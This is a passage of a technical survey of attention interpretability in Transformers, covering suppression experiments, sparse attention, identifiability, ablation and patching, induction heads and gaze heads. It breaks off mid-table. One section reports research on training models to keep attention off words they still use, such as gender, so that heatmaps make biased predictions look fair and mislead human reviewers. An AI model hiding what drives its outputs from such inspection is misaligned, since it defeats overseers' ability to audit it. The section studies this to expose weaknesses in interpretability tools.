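Suppression for only the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Chen and colleagues chose this setting because it had the lowest loss at 100,000 steps among those they tried, so part of the gain may be due to chance. Brief suppression also made the jump in UAS earlier and larger, whereas longer suppression weakened the jump and eventually prevented it.

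Lifting the penalty at about 6,000 steps produced the worst models. At that point, models that kept the penalty throughout training had their own drop in loss, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy based on more distant context. These models improved at predicting hidden words in long stretches of text before they improved in short ones.

Among 25 public BERT models trained from different random seeds, the UAS did not correlate significantly with either loss or BLiMP accuracy. This can be consistent with the suppression experiment if all 25 models had more than the minimum syntactic attention needed for grammatical ability. But it means that a higher UAS is no reason to expect a finished model to be better at grammar.

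### Whether the penalty isolates syntax

Grammatically linked words are often adjacent, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. A head that always attends to the previous word would incur the penalty whenever the two words are linked.

In the suppressed models, nearby words no longer received most of the attention, which fits this concern. Some of the loss in grammatical ability may therefore come from losing short-range information of any kind. Chen and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training a control that penalised attention between words that are equally close but have no grammatical link, but they did not.

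The penalty also applies to weights rather than rankings, so a model could reduce it by spreading its attention more evenly. The entropy of the suppressed models should show whether this happened, but the paper reports it as higher than normal in the text and lower than normal in a figure caption. The paper's interpretation, that attention remained on a few tokens, fits only the lower value. If that value is correct, suppression mostly moved attention elsewhere instead of flattening it.

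A strong penalty or reward can also do harm by competing with the original goal of predicting words. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for suppression. Each pair contributes at most 2 to the sum, so by the formula a passage with 400 linked pairs could add as much as 0.8 to the loss, which is large compared with a normal loss of 1.77. The poor results from constant promotion therefore do not show that syntactic attention is harmful when it develops naturally.

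The best evidence for a causal link is that when Chen and colleagues shifted the jump in UAS to different times, the jump in BLiMP accuracy still followed it. They acknowledge that the cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself. The experiment is good evidence that attention to nearby related words helps a model learn grammar, but weaker evidence that the grammatical relation matters independently of distance.

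### Giving a model the attention pattern it has yet to learn

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested attention placement by copying attention weights from a later checkpoint into an earlier one. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds per size. One task was to complete a repeated string of digits. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints, at a point in training that varied with the seed.

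For each head, they recorded the attention weights just after the jump and inserted them into the same head just before it, leaving the earlier model's parameters unchanged. They then selected the 16 heads where this raised the probability of the right answer most. Inserting all 16 patterns together recovered most of the jump, so the earlier model could already do much of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

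Two heads in the digit task changed from nearly uniform attention to a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern, so their attention became sharper and better placed at the same time. A head in a task with two names was more like head B in the first table. It first gave considerable weight to "John", the wrong answer, then moved most of its weight to "Mary", the right one.

Baherwani and colleagues selected heads by their effect on a single prompt, so those heads might have less effect on another. They tested this on several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model. For an average pair of prompts, the heads selected for both made up 23% of those selected for either, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. Many of the highest-ranked heads were turning into sinks, which suggests that some heads helped the model by becoming less active. For this reason, they also excluded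 heads whose weight on the first token increased in every row.

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have one. In one task, the input is 16 random bits, and each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise). A one-layer model learned the output bits in sudden jumps. At one jump, the entropy of two heads fell together as they began to attend to the right inputs for one output.

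Sharper attention is not always better. Computing the parity of three bits, for example, requires all three, and with only two the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A head that attends equally to all three bits has an entropy of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, while a head that attends to just one has an entropy of zero but cannot solve the task by itself.

They then added a bias to the scores before softmax:

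$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + c\,A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if output $i$ depends on input $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a constant. With this bias, the model learned the task almost immediately. In a harder version with eight relevant bits for each output, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias, but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it.

The bias changes both how sharp attention is and where it falls, but the benefit must come from where it falls, since the other input bits carry no information about the answer. The result was similar in a second task, where each output depends on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. Longer rows greatly delayed learning without the bias, but with it learning began after about 100 steps at any length. In both tasks the correct positions are fixed in advance. Baherwani and colleagues did not try the bias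 on natural language, where the right token to attend to depends on the words.

### Training for sparse attention

Some researchers make attention sparse so that there are fewer connections to interpret. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the methods for building interpretability into a model.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a finished model and train it further. They give every pair of tokens a switch $A_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1:

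$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(A_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j).$$

The additional training minimises the expected number of open switches while keeping the prediction loss within a set limit.

| Model | Original loss | Loss limit | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

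The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits, so sparsity did little to worsen the models' performance. The texts for GPT-2 were 64 tokens long, so 0.22% is only five to nine connections per head, depending on whether the total includes cells hidden by the causal mask. Most rows must therefore be empty.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. To copy a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original.

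The reduction in connections is partly expected, because training had already removed more than 99% of them. The reduction in heads is more informative because the penalty does not count heads directly. But the switches act after softmax and, like the gates described earlier, let a head output nothing without needing a sink. Some of the deleted connections were probably sinks or small leftover weights that softmax required in the original model.

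The sparse model may also have learned new attention patterns during the additional training. The connections that remain show what the sparse model uses, but the original model may have produced the same answer in a different way.

In *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025) compared equally sparse models that attended to different tokens, to separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of token choice. In one model, each token attended only to the five tokens with the highest scores (top-k attention). In others, each token attended to five tokens at fixed positions, such as its neighbours. They trained these models and a standard one on eight artificial tasks.

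Top-k attention learned faster than full attention on seven of the eight tasks. The smallest speedup cut the time to reach 95% accuracy on the training data from 167 passes through the data to 121, and the largest cut it from 53 to 6. On the eighth task, all the models learned very quickly. The models with fixed positions showed no consistent gain, so sparsity alone does not explain the faster learning.

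Ram and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on how much the attention weights can change when the scores change. If a row keeps $k$ tokens whose scores span a range $\delta$, the bound for fixed positions is proportional to $e^{\delta}/k$. The bound for top-k attention has an additional factor of $1 + 1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between a kept score and a dropped one. Keeping only the highest scores usually makes $\delta$ much smaller, which makes training more stable. On this account, sparse attention helps because the kept scores are similar, so the weights within a sparse row can be fairly even.

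The word "semantic" in the paper's title refers to high query-key scores, not to the meanings of words. Faster learning did not always mean the model had found the underlying rule. On four of the eight tasks, accuracy on new examples was close to chance with every type of attention, even though full attention could fit the training data perfectly.

### What would count as evidence of a learned dependency

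A sharp attention pattern is evidence of a learned dependency only if the head selects the related token more often than a positional baseline does. For syntactic attention, the baseline should match the distances between related words, because many of them are adjacent.

The result must also hold when the temperature changes. Changing the temperature never reorders the weights within a single row, but it can change average weights and comparisons between rows. When researchers compare two checkpoints, they can rescale the scores of one until the head has the same entropy in both. If the related token still has more weight at the later checkpoint, sharpening alone cannot explain the increase.

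Finally, removing the head must impair the ability that is supposed to depend on the relation, and impair it more than removing another equally sharp head does. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows why this comparison is needed. TabPFN-2.5 is a Transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Each layer has three heads that connect a table's columns, and Gupta and colleagues studied these heads using two artificial datasets. In one dataset, the number to predict was $a \cdot b + c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ were the other columns.

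Two heads in the first layer were equally sharp on this dataset, with an entropy of 0.22 on a scale where 1 means uniform attention. Removing one of them shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of removing any other head in any layer. Removing the other had almost no effect. On the second dataset, with 50 columns, the two heads again had similar entropies (0.24 and 0.22), and only the first had a noticeable effect when removed.

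Two artificial datasets cannot show how common such pairs are, but they are enough to show that sharpness is not a reliable sign of importance. Gupta and colleagues did not examine which columns the two heads attended to, so the difference may lie in where the heads attended, in the value vectors, or in how easily the rest of the model can compensate for losing each head.

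## Tests of whether different weights give the same output

Removing a head tests only whether the model depends on the head as a whole. To test whether the model depends on that head's particular attention pattern, researchers can keep the head, change its attention weights and check whether the output changes. If very different weights give the same output, the observed weights are not the only possible account of how the model reached its answer. A dispute over this began in 2019, mostly about small recurrent classifiers.

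### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their main design, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single row of attention weights combines these vectors, and a final layer turns the result into a prediction. With two classes, the prediction is

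$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing them should change the prediction.

Their two other measures of importance were the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed, and the change in the prediction when a word is removed. The table gives each measure's average rank correlation with the attention weights. The "averaging model" processes each word separately instead of using an LSTM.

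| Texts | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, word removal | Averaging model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The LSTM's weights agreed only weakly with either measure, while the two measures usually agreed better with each other. Agreement was much higher in the averaging model. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because an LSTM's vector for a word also contains information about other words, so a weight on the vector is not simply a weight on the word.

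"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. In many texts the prediction typically changed very little, even when one word had originally received a large weight. The paper then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The difference was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for weights on entirely different tokens. Many of the adversarial weights came close to this maximum. In one film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was 0.01, or strongly negative, with both.

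Hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception, since changing the attention weights in these records often changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in them are almost decisive evidence of diabetes. They acknowledge that the model's attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

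### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the adversarial rows of attention weights, because they had searched for each row separately and bypassed the part of the model that computes attention. They also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

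In a two-class model, it is also very easy to find different weights that give the same output. If $z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$, the prediction depends on the weights only through the sum $\sum_t \alpha_t z_t$. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 tokens. For a review of that length, keeping the sum fixed and the weights adding to one imposes two equations on 179 weights, which leaves at least 177 independent ways to change them.

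Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks need attention by training the LSTM with equal weights on every word. On one set of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights on such a task reveals little, because the model does almost as well with equal weights. They therefore dropped both news datasets.

They also trained the same model with eight random seeds to see how much attention weights vary without adversarial training. The weights were similar across seeds for short film-review excerpts but varied widely for records of patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those records less remarkable.

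Next, they took the LSTM's weights and imposed them on a simpler diagnostic network that processes each word without its context. If the weights fall on informative words, they should help this network too. Finally, they trained whole adversarial models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, using the loss

$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

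The first term measures the difference between the predictions of the adversarial model $a$ and the original model $b$, and the second rewards a difference between their weights. The table gives F1 scores.

| Network and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review excerpts | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
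| Diagnostic, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Diagnostic, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Diagnostic, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Diagnostic, weights from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the diagnostic network more than weights the network learned on its own, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial weights did badly on three of the four datasets.

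The adversarial models could still be accurate. On full film reviews, the one in the last row had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original model's, although its weights diverged from the original ones by an average of 0.615. Its LSTM had probably moved the relevant information to the words it attended to, which the diagnostic network cannot do. On diabetes, the adversarial model's F1 score fell to 0.690 at a similar divergence. Both sides are therefore partly right, because ordinary training puts weight on informative words, but a model can sometimes be just as accurate without doing so.

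These results may also be specific to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) failed to train adversarial models that produced different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention away from chosen words while still using them. They added a penalty to the usual loss,

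$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_t \alpha_t m_t\Big),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a word to be hidden and 0 otherwise. The penalty is zero when the hidden words receive no weight and grows without limit as they take all of it.

Unlike the earlier studies, they also tested a Transformer, BERT. BERT classifies a text from the final vector of its opening marker, so they penalised attention from this marker to the hidden words. They also blocked attention between the hidden words and the other words, to stop information leaking between them. The table shows the largest average share of attention that any head gave to the hidden words.

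| Task | Hidden words | Accuracy without them | Normal accuracy and attention share | Penalised accuracy and attention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2%, 99.7% | 97.4%, under 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 72.8% | 100%, 99.7% | 99.8%, under 0.0001% |
| Sentiment, with an irrelevant sentence added | The film review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.2%, under 0.001% |
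| Admission to graduate school | Rank and percentile | 68.2% | 74.7%, 28.9% | 75.9%, under 0.01% |

Without the film review, BERT could only have guessed in the sentiment task, so it must have used words in the review that received almost no visible attention. The simpler models could not always do this. An LSTM's accuracy on the same task fell from 76.9% to 61.0% under the penalty.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how some of the simpler models got around the penalty. In the gender task, the LSTM passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring words. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero after training, the LSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. A model that could not pass information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer instead, which offset their small weights. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when the pronouns' weights were set to zero.

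They then showed three graduate students the words highlighted by attention in LSTMs that distinguished surgeons from other physicians. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention and 0% with the penalised attention, although the penalised model was about as accurate and still used gender. The students rated its highlights nearly as trustworthy as the original ones (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00).

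Three readers are too few to estimate how often people would be fooled, but the models show that a developer could make biased decisions look fair on a heatmap. This answers the objection that no trained model would produce misleading weights. However, the penalty caused the misleading weights in these models, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

### From recurrent classifiers to Transformers

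*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that these studies mostly tested classifiers. Mixed information is also a problem in language models, since each position in a Transformer also holds content from other tokens after the first layer. But alternative weights may be harder to find, because a next-word prediction has to get thousands of probabilities right, not just one, and a Transformer has many heads whose outputs later layers process further.

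For a single head, however, algebra alone can show that alternatives exist. *On Identifiability in Transformers* calls the weights in a row identifiable if the head's output and value vectors determine them uniquely. Suppose a token can attend to $n$ tokens whose value vectors have $d_v$ entries, and let $\delta_j$ be the change in the weight on token $j$. The output stays the same if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j v_j = 0.$$

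Changing each attention weight by $\delta_j$ leaves the output unchanged if $\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$, which is one equation for each entry of the value vectors $v_j$. With 512 tokens and 64 entries, there are 64 equations in 512 unknowns, so at least $512 - 64 = 448$ independent directions of change leave the output unchanged. The weights must still sum to one, which adds the equation $\sum_j \delta_j = 0$ and leaves at least 447 directions. The new weights must also be positive. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

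The toy row for "bark" has four tokens and value vectors with two entries, so the same calculation leaves $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$ direction, $(-2, -2, 1, 3)$. A step of −0.03 along it gives the second row below.

| Weights | Both | old | dogs | bark | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | (0.94, 1.62) |
| Alternative | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.01 | (0.94, 1.62) |

There are infinitely many alternatives, but all give "dogs" a weight between 0.73 and 0.78, because a larger step would make another weight negative. The number of directions therefore does not determine how different the alternatives can be. They may differ a great deal in a long row with spread-out weights, but they usually differ little if one token has nearly all the weight. Under a causal mask, the early rows may have no alternatives because they contain too few tokens.

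Non-identifiability means only that other weights could have given the same output. We can still tell which weights the head used by recording them as the model runs.

### Weights that the head can produce

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that a head may be unable to produce these alternatives. If its queries and keys have 64 entries each, its score matrix has a rank of at most 64. To test this, they trained a small Transformer on film reviews and took a sample of reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long. For each one, they constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices. Every alternative needed a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce.

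This test was unlikely to find a reachable alternative even if many exist, because the researchers chose the changes at random and random matrices almost never have low rank. Counting equations suggests that reachable alternatives exist. A 512-by-512 score matrix of rank 64 can vary in $64 \times (2 \times 512 - 64) = 61{,}440$ independent ways, while keeping all 512 outputs fixed imposes only $512 \times 64 = 32{,}768$ equations. So for a single text without a causal mask, a head could normally produce other weights with the same outputs if its query and key matrices were different. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider attention weights prone to be non-unique.

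However, a head uses the same matrices for every text, and a change that makes no difference in one text may alter the output in another. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows that a model's outputs on several chosen inputs constrain both its value matrices and the matrices that produce its scores. Studying a head across many texts can therefore narrow down what it computes in a way that studying one row cannot.

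### Effective attention

*On Identifiability in Transformers* proposes to remove the part of each row that makes no difference to the output. What remains is called effective attention. If $V$ is the matrix whose rows are the value vectors, and $P$ projects a row onto the directions of change that $V$ cancels, then

$$\alpha^{\text{eff}} = \alpha - P\alpha, \qquad \alpha^{\text{eff}}V = \alpha V.$$

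This method gives a token with a value vector of zero an effective weight of zero, so it removes attention sinks that contribute nothing to the output. In BERT, it removed the large peak of attention to the separator token in the middle layers.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared ordinary and effective attention in BERT after training it on five language tasks. They used an image classifier to sort 1,000 attention matrices per task by visual pattern. On four tasks, vertical stripes appeared in 37% to 47% of the ordinary matrices and 9% to 17% of the effective ones. On the fifth, the share hardly changed (17.6% and 15.4%). The separator and punctuation received less weight in effective attention, but the opening marker did not, although Kobayashi and colleagues had found from vector lengths that it too contributed little.

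Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention because it better reflects what reaches the output. But their image classifier was trained on ordinary attention matrices, so its labels for effective attention matrices may be less reliable. Effective weights can also be negative, so they are hard to interpret as shares of attention.

A more basic problem is that effective attention depends only on the head's output and the value vectors. Two tokens with the same value vector always get the same effective weight, even if the head gives one a weight of 0.8 and the other almost nothing. In the toy row, the effective weights are 0.11, 0.30, 0.66 and 0.06, so "old" has three times its original weight. Effective attention is one way to describe the output, but it can hide which token the head selected.

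Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, try to avoid negative weights with a variant called efficient attention. It removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the row's sum, so the new weights still sum to one. They say they prove that none of these weights can be negative, but a small example contradicts this. If three tokens have one-dimensional values of 1, 0 and −1 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the efficient weights are 0.818, 0.333 and −0.152. The output is 0.97 with both sets of weights.

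Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on the recurrent classifiers from the earlier dispute, not on full Transformers. Predictions stayed almost the same when efficient weights replaced the original ones, as the algebra guarantees. To show that different efficient weights give different predictions, they replaced each weight $\alpha_t$ with $1 - \alpha_t$. In a text of 179 words, the new weights sum to 178 instead of 1, so the predictions may have changed simply because the output became much larger. Their method gives a unique set of weights for each output and set of value vectors, but that does not mean those weights cause the prediction.

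### Brackets without a visible stack

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied a task whose structure is fully known. The input is a string of brackets that must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A program would normally solve this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the most recent at the top. One would therefore expect a head to attend to the last unmatched open bracket.

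They trained two-layer Transformers with one head per layer on two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the networks predicted the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. To measure how much the patterns varied, they trained each design from 40 random starting points and, for each pair of networks, added up the squared differences between their attention matrices on the same string. This sum averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random matrices.

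The theory explains why so many patterns work. A matched pair of brackets makes no difference to what may come next, so its two contributions to the output should cancel. If their scores are $s_{\text{open}}$ and $s_{\text{close}}$, this requires

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}v_{\text{close}} = 0,$$

after a normalization step has subtracted each vector's mean. Otherwise, adding more and more copies of the pair would eventually drown out the rest of the string. Wen and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the first layer, a network needs this balance to be right at every length. Many different attention patterns satisfy it.

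A network can predict which bracket may come next even when its attention weights are all equal. If the first layer has marked each bracket with its type and depth, and matching brackets have opposite value vectors, the round brackets in "[()" cancel and only the square one remains, so the network can predict that "]" may come next. In the experiments, networks with equal attention weights were more than 99% accurate. Their heatmaps would be the same as those of a head that has learned nothing, because these networks store what they have learned in the value vectors and the other layers.

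How much the networks vary depends partly on how constrained they are. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell from over 2 to 0.24. They note that readable patterns can still emerge. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a group of heads that recognises nested brackets in a Transformer trained on natural language. The bracket experiments show that a network can solve a structured task without a matching attention pattern, but they don't measure how often language models do so.

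### Which readings fail

Similar weights can also accompany different outputs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to use a particular word. When the word was a very likely continuation, average attention to it in the instruction was 0.011 if the model used the word anyway and 0.012 if it did not. These averages do not indicate which instructions the model will follow, although averaging over heads and layers could hide a difference in a single head.

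Each result in the dispute rules out a different reading of attention weights.

| Evidence | Reading it defeats |
|---|---|
| Shuffled and adversarial weights | The prediction must depend on the words with the largest weights |
| The diagnostic network | Learned weights are arbitrary |
| Models trained to hide words | A word with almost no weight has no influence |
| The identifiability proof | Only the observed weights could have produced the head's output |
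| Bracket networks | A model that has learned a structure must show it in its attention pattern |

These results don't undermine the claim that a BERT head attends from objects to their verbs, because that claim is about the weights the head produces across many sentences. Other weights might have given the same output in one of those sentences, but the head would still have to detect the relation to attend to the right word so often.

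## Interventions on attention in trained models

An attention head can reliably detect a grammatical relation even when its output has no effect on the rest of the model. Researchers therefore test whether a trained model uses an attention pattern by changing the pattern and checking whether the model's output changes.

### What each method changes

Ablation removes a component of a model. The most drastic version sets a head's output to zero, which removes both the attention pattern and the value vectors. A milder version gives every token in a row of the attention matrix the same weight, which removes the pattern but keeps the value vectors. If the first harms the model's performance and the second doesn't, performance depends on the head but not on its attention pattern.

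In activation patching, researchers run a model on two sentences that differ in one respect, save an internal vector from the first run and insert it into the second. If the output moves towards the first sentence's answer, that vector carried the relevant difference. Researchers can patch a head's attention weights to test which positions it moves information from, or its value vectors to test what information it moves.

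Biasing adds a number to chosen scores before softmax. If the chosen tokens have a total weight of $m$ and each of their scores rises by $\delta$, their new total is

$$m' = \frac{m e^{\delta}}{m e^{\delta} + 1 - m}.$$

This tests whether more attention to those tokens is enough to change the output. The value vectors in that layer stay the same, although later layers receive different inputs.

The toy row for "bark" shows how much the choice of method matters.

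| Intervention | Both | old | dogs | bark | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | (0.94, 1.62) |
| Head's output set to zero | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | (0, 0) |
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (1, 0.75) |
| "dogs" deleted after softmax | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | (0.18, 0.10) |
| "dogs" masked before softmax | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | (0.73, 0.42) |
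| Bias of 2 on "old" | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.06 | (0.57, 1.37) |

Two of these interventions remove "dogs" but give very different outputs. Masking "dogs" before softmax raises the other weights so they sum to one, and the head then adds about four times as much of "old" and "bark". A change in the model's answer could come from this extra content rather than the loss of "dogs".

If an attention sink has a weight of 0.98, masking it before softmax would multiply the other weights by 50. Setting its weight to zero after softmax avoids this, but the row then sums to less than one, which did not occur in training.

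### Induction heads

Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and make the model more likely to predict it. They are the classic case in which a visible pattern, a mechanism and a causal effect agree. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

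The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it. The second can then attend to a position whose previous token matches the current one.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. They studied 34 Transformers throughout training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations.

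In every multi-layer model studied, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the in-context learning ability appeared in the same period. Changing the architecture to shift when induction heads could form also shifted when in-context learning improved. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and the grades fall as the models grow.

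| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feedforward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the causal test to somewhat larger models. It set the output of every induction head to zero in models that had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it could do part of the task without induction heads. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect in any of the models.

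This is strong evidence that induction heads matter beyond toy models, but it doesn't show how much of in-context learning they explain in ordinary text, where a model can use context in many ways that artificial sequences leave out. The definition also covers heads that behave differently from each other, such as the two in GPT-2 Small that need matches of different lengths.

### Replacing heads with short programs

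If researchers understand an attention pattern, they should be able to write down a rule that reproduces it. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a language model to write such rules as Python programs. For each head, the model received summaries of the head's attention on simple children's stories and wrote a program that takes only the text and outputs a full attention matrix. They produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, for about $150.

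They scored each program by the overlap between its matrix $\hat A$ and the real one $A$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}.$$

A program that puts a share $d$ of the attention weight on the wrong tokens scores $(1-d)/(1+d)$. For example, a program that always attends to the previous word misplaces 24% of the weight in the toy row for "bark" and scores 0.61.

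Hayes and colleagues then picked the best program for each head from the whole library. They report average scores of 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.74 for TinyLlama in their main text, but 0.61 and 0.67 in an appendix. By either set of figures, the GPT-2 programs misplaced roughly a fifth of the attention. The best program was usually written for a different head (95.8% of the time for GPT-2), which suggests that many heads follow a few common patterns. In GPT-2, many of the best programs mainly attend to the first token.

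The causal test replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs' weights, starting with the best-fitting heads, and kept the model's value vectors. Replacing a quarter of the heads this way raised perplexity on the stories by as little as 16%. Using programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% after only 5–10% of heads were replaced.

Zeroing the same heads is a more demanding comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, zeroing heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues think this is because the heads replaced first are largely attention sinks, which the model can almost do without.

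They also report that replacing 30–40% of heads did not significantly lower scores on question-answering tests, and conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. The evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because deleting the heads outright gave nearly the same scores until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each test also had only 200 questions, too few to detect a small drop in scores. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that simple rules capture something the models use.

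### Redirecting attention in vision-language models

The largest positive effect comes from models that answer questions about images. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads in its language layers, using comic strips with six panels. They asked the model what was happening in each panel in turn and recorded how much attention each head gave to each panel. A head's gaze score is its average attention to the panel in question:

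$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk},$$

where $A_{kk}$ is the weight on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$.

When the model described the whole strip, attention in the 100 highest-scoring heads also moved from one panel to the next within a few tokens of when the description did.

To test whether this attention matters, Gandikota and Bau biased these heads' scores towards one panel and away from the other five. They then asked the model about the main event in the strip, without naming a panel. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. Over 500 new strips, with each panel targeted once, the answer matched the target 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

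The same procedure worked in several other models. The table gives the best accuracy over a range of head counts, with two controls.

| Model | Gaze heads | Other heads | All heads | Number of gaze heads redirected |
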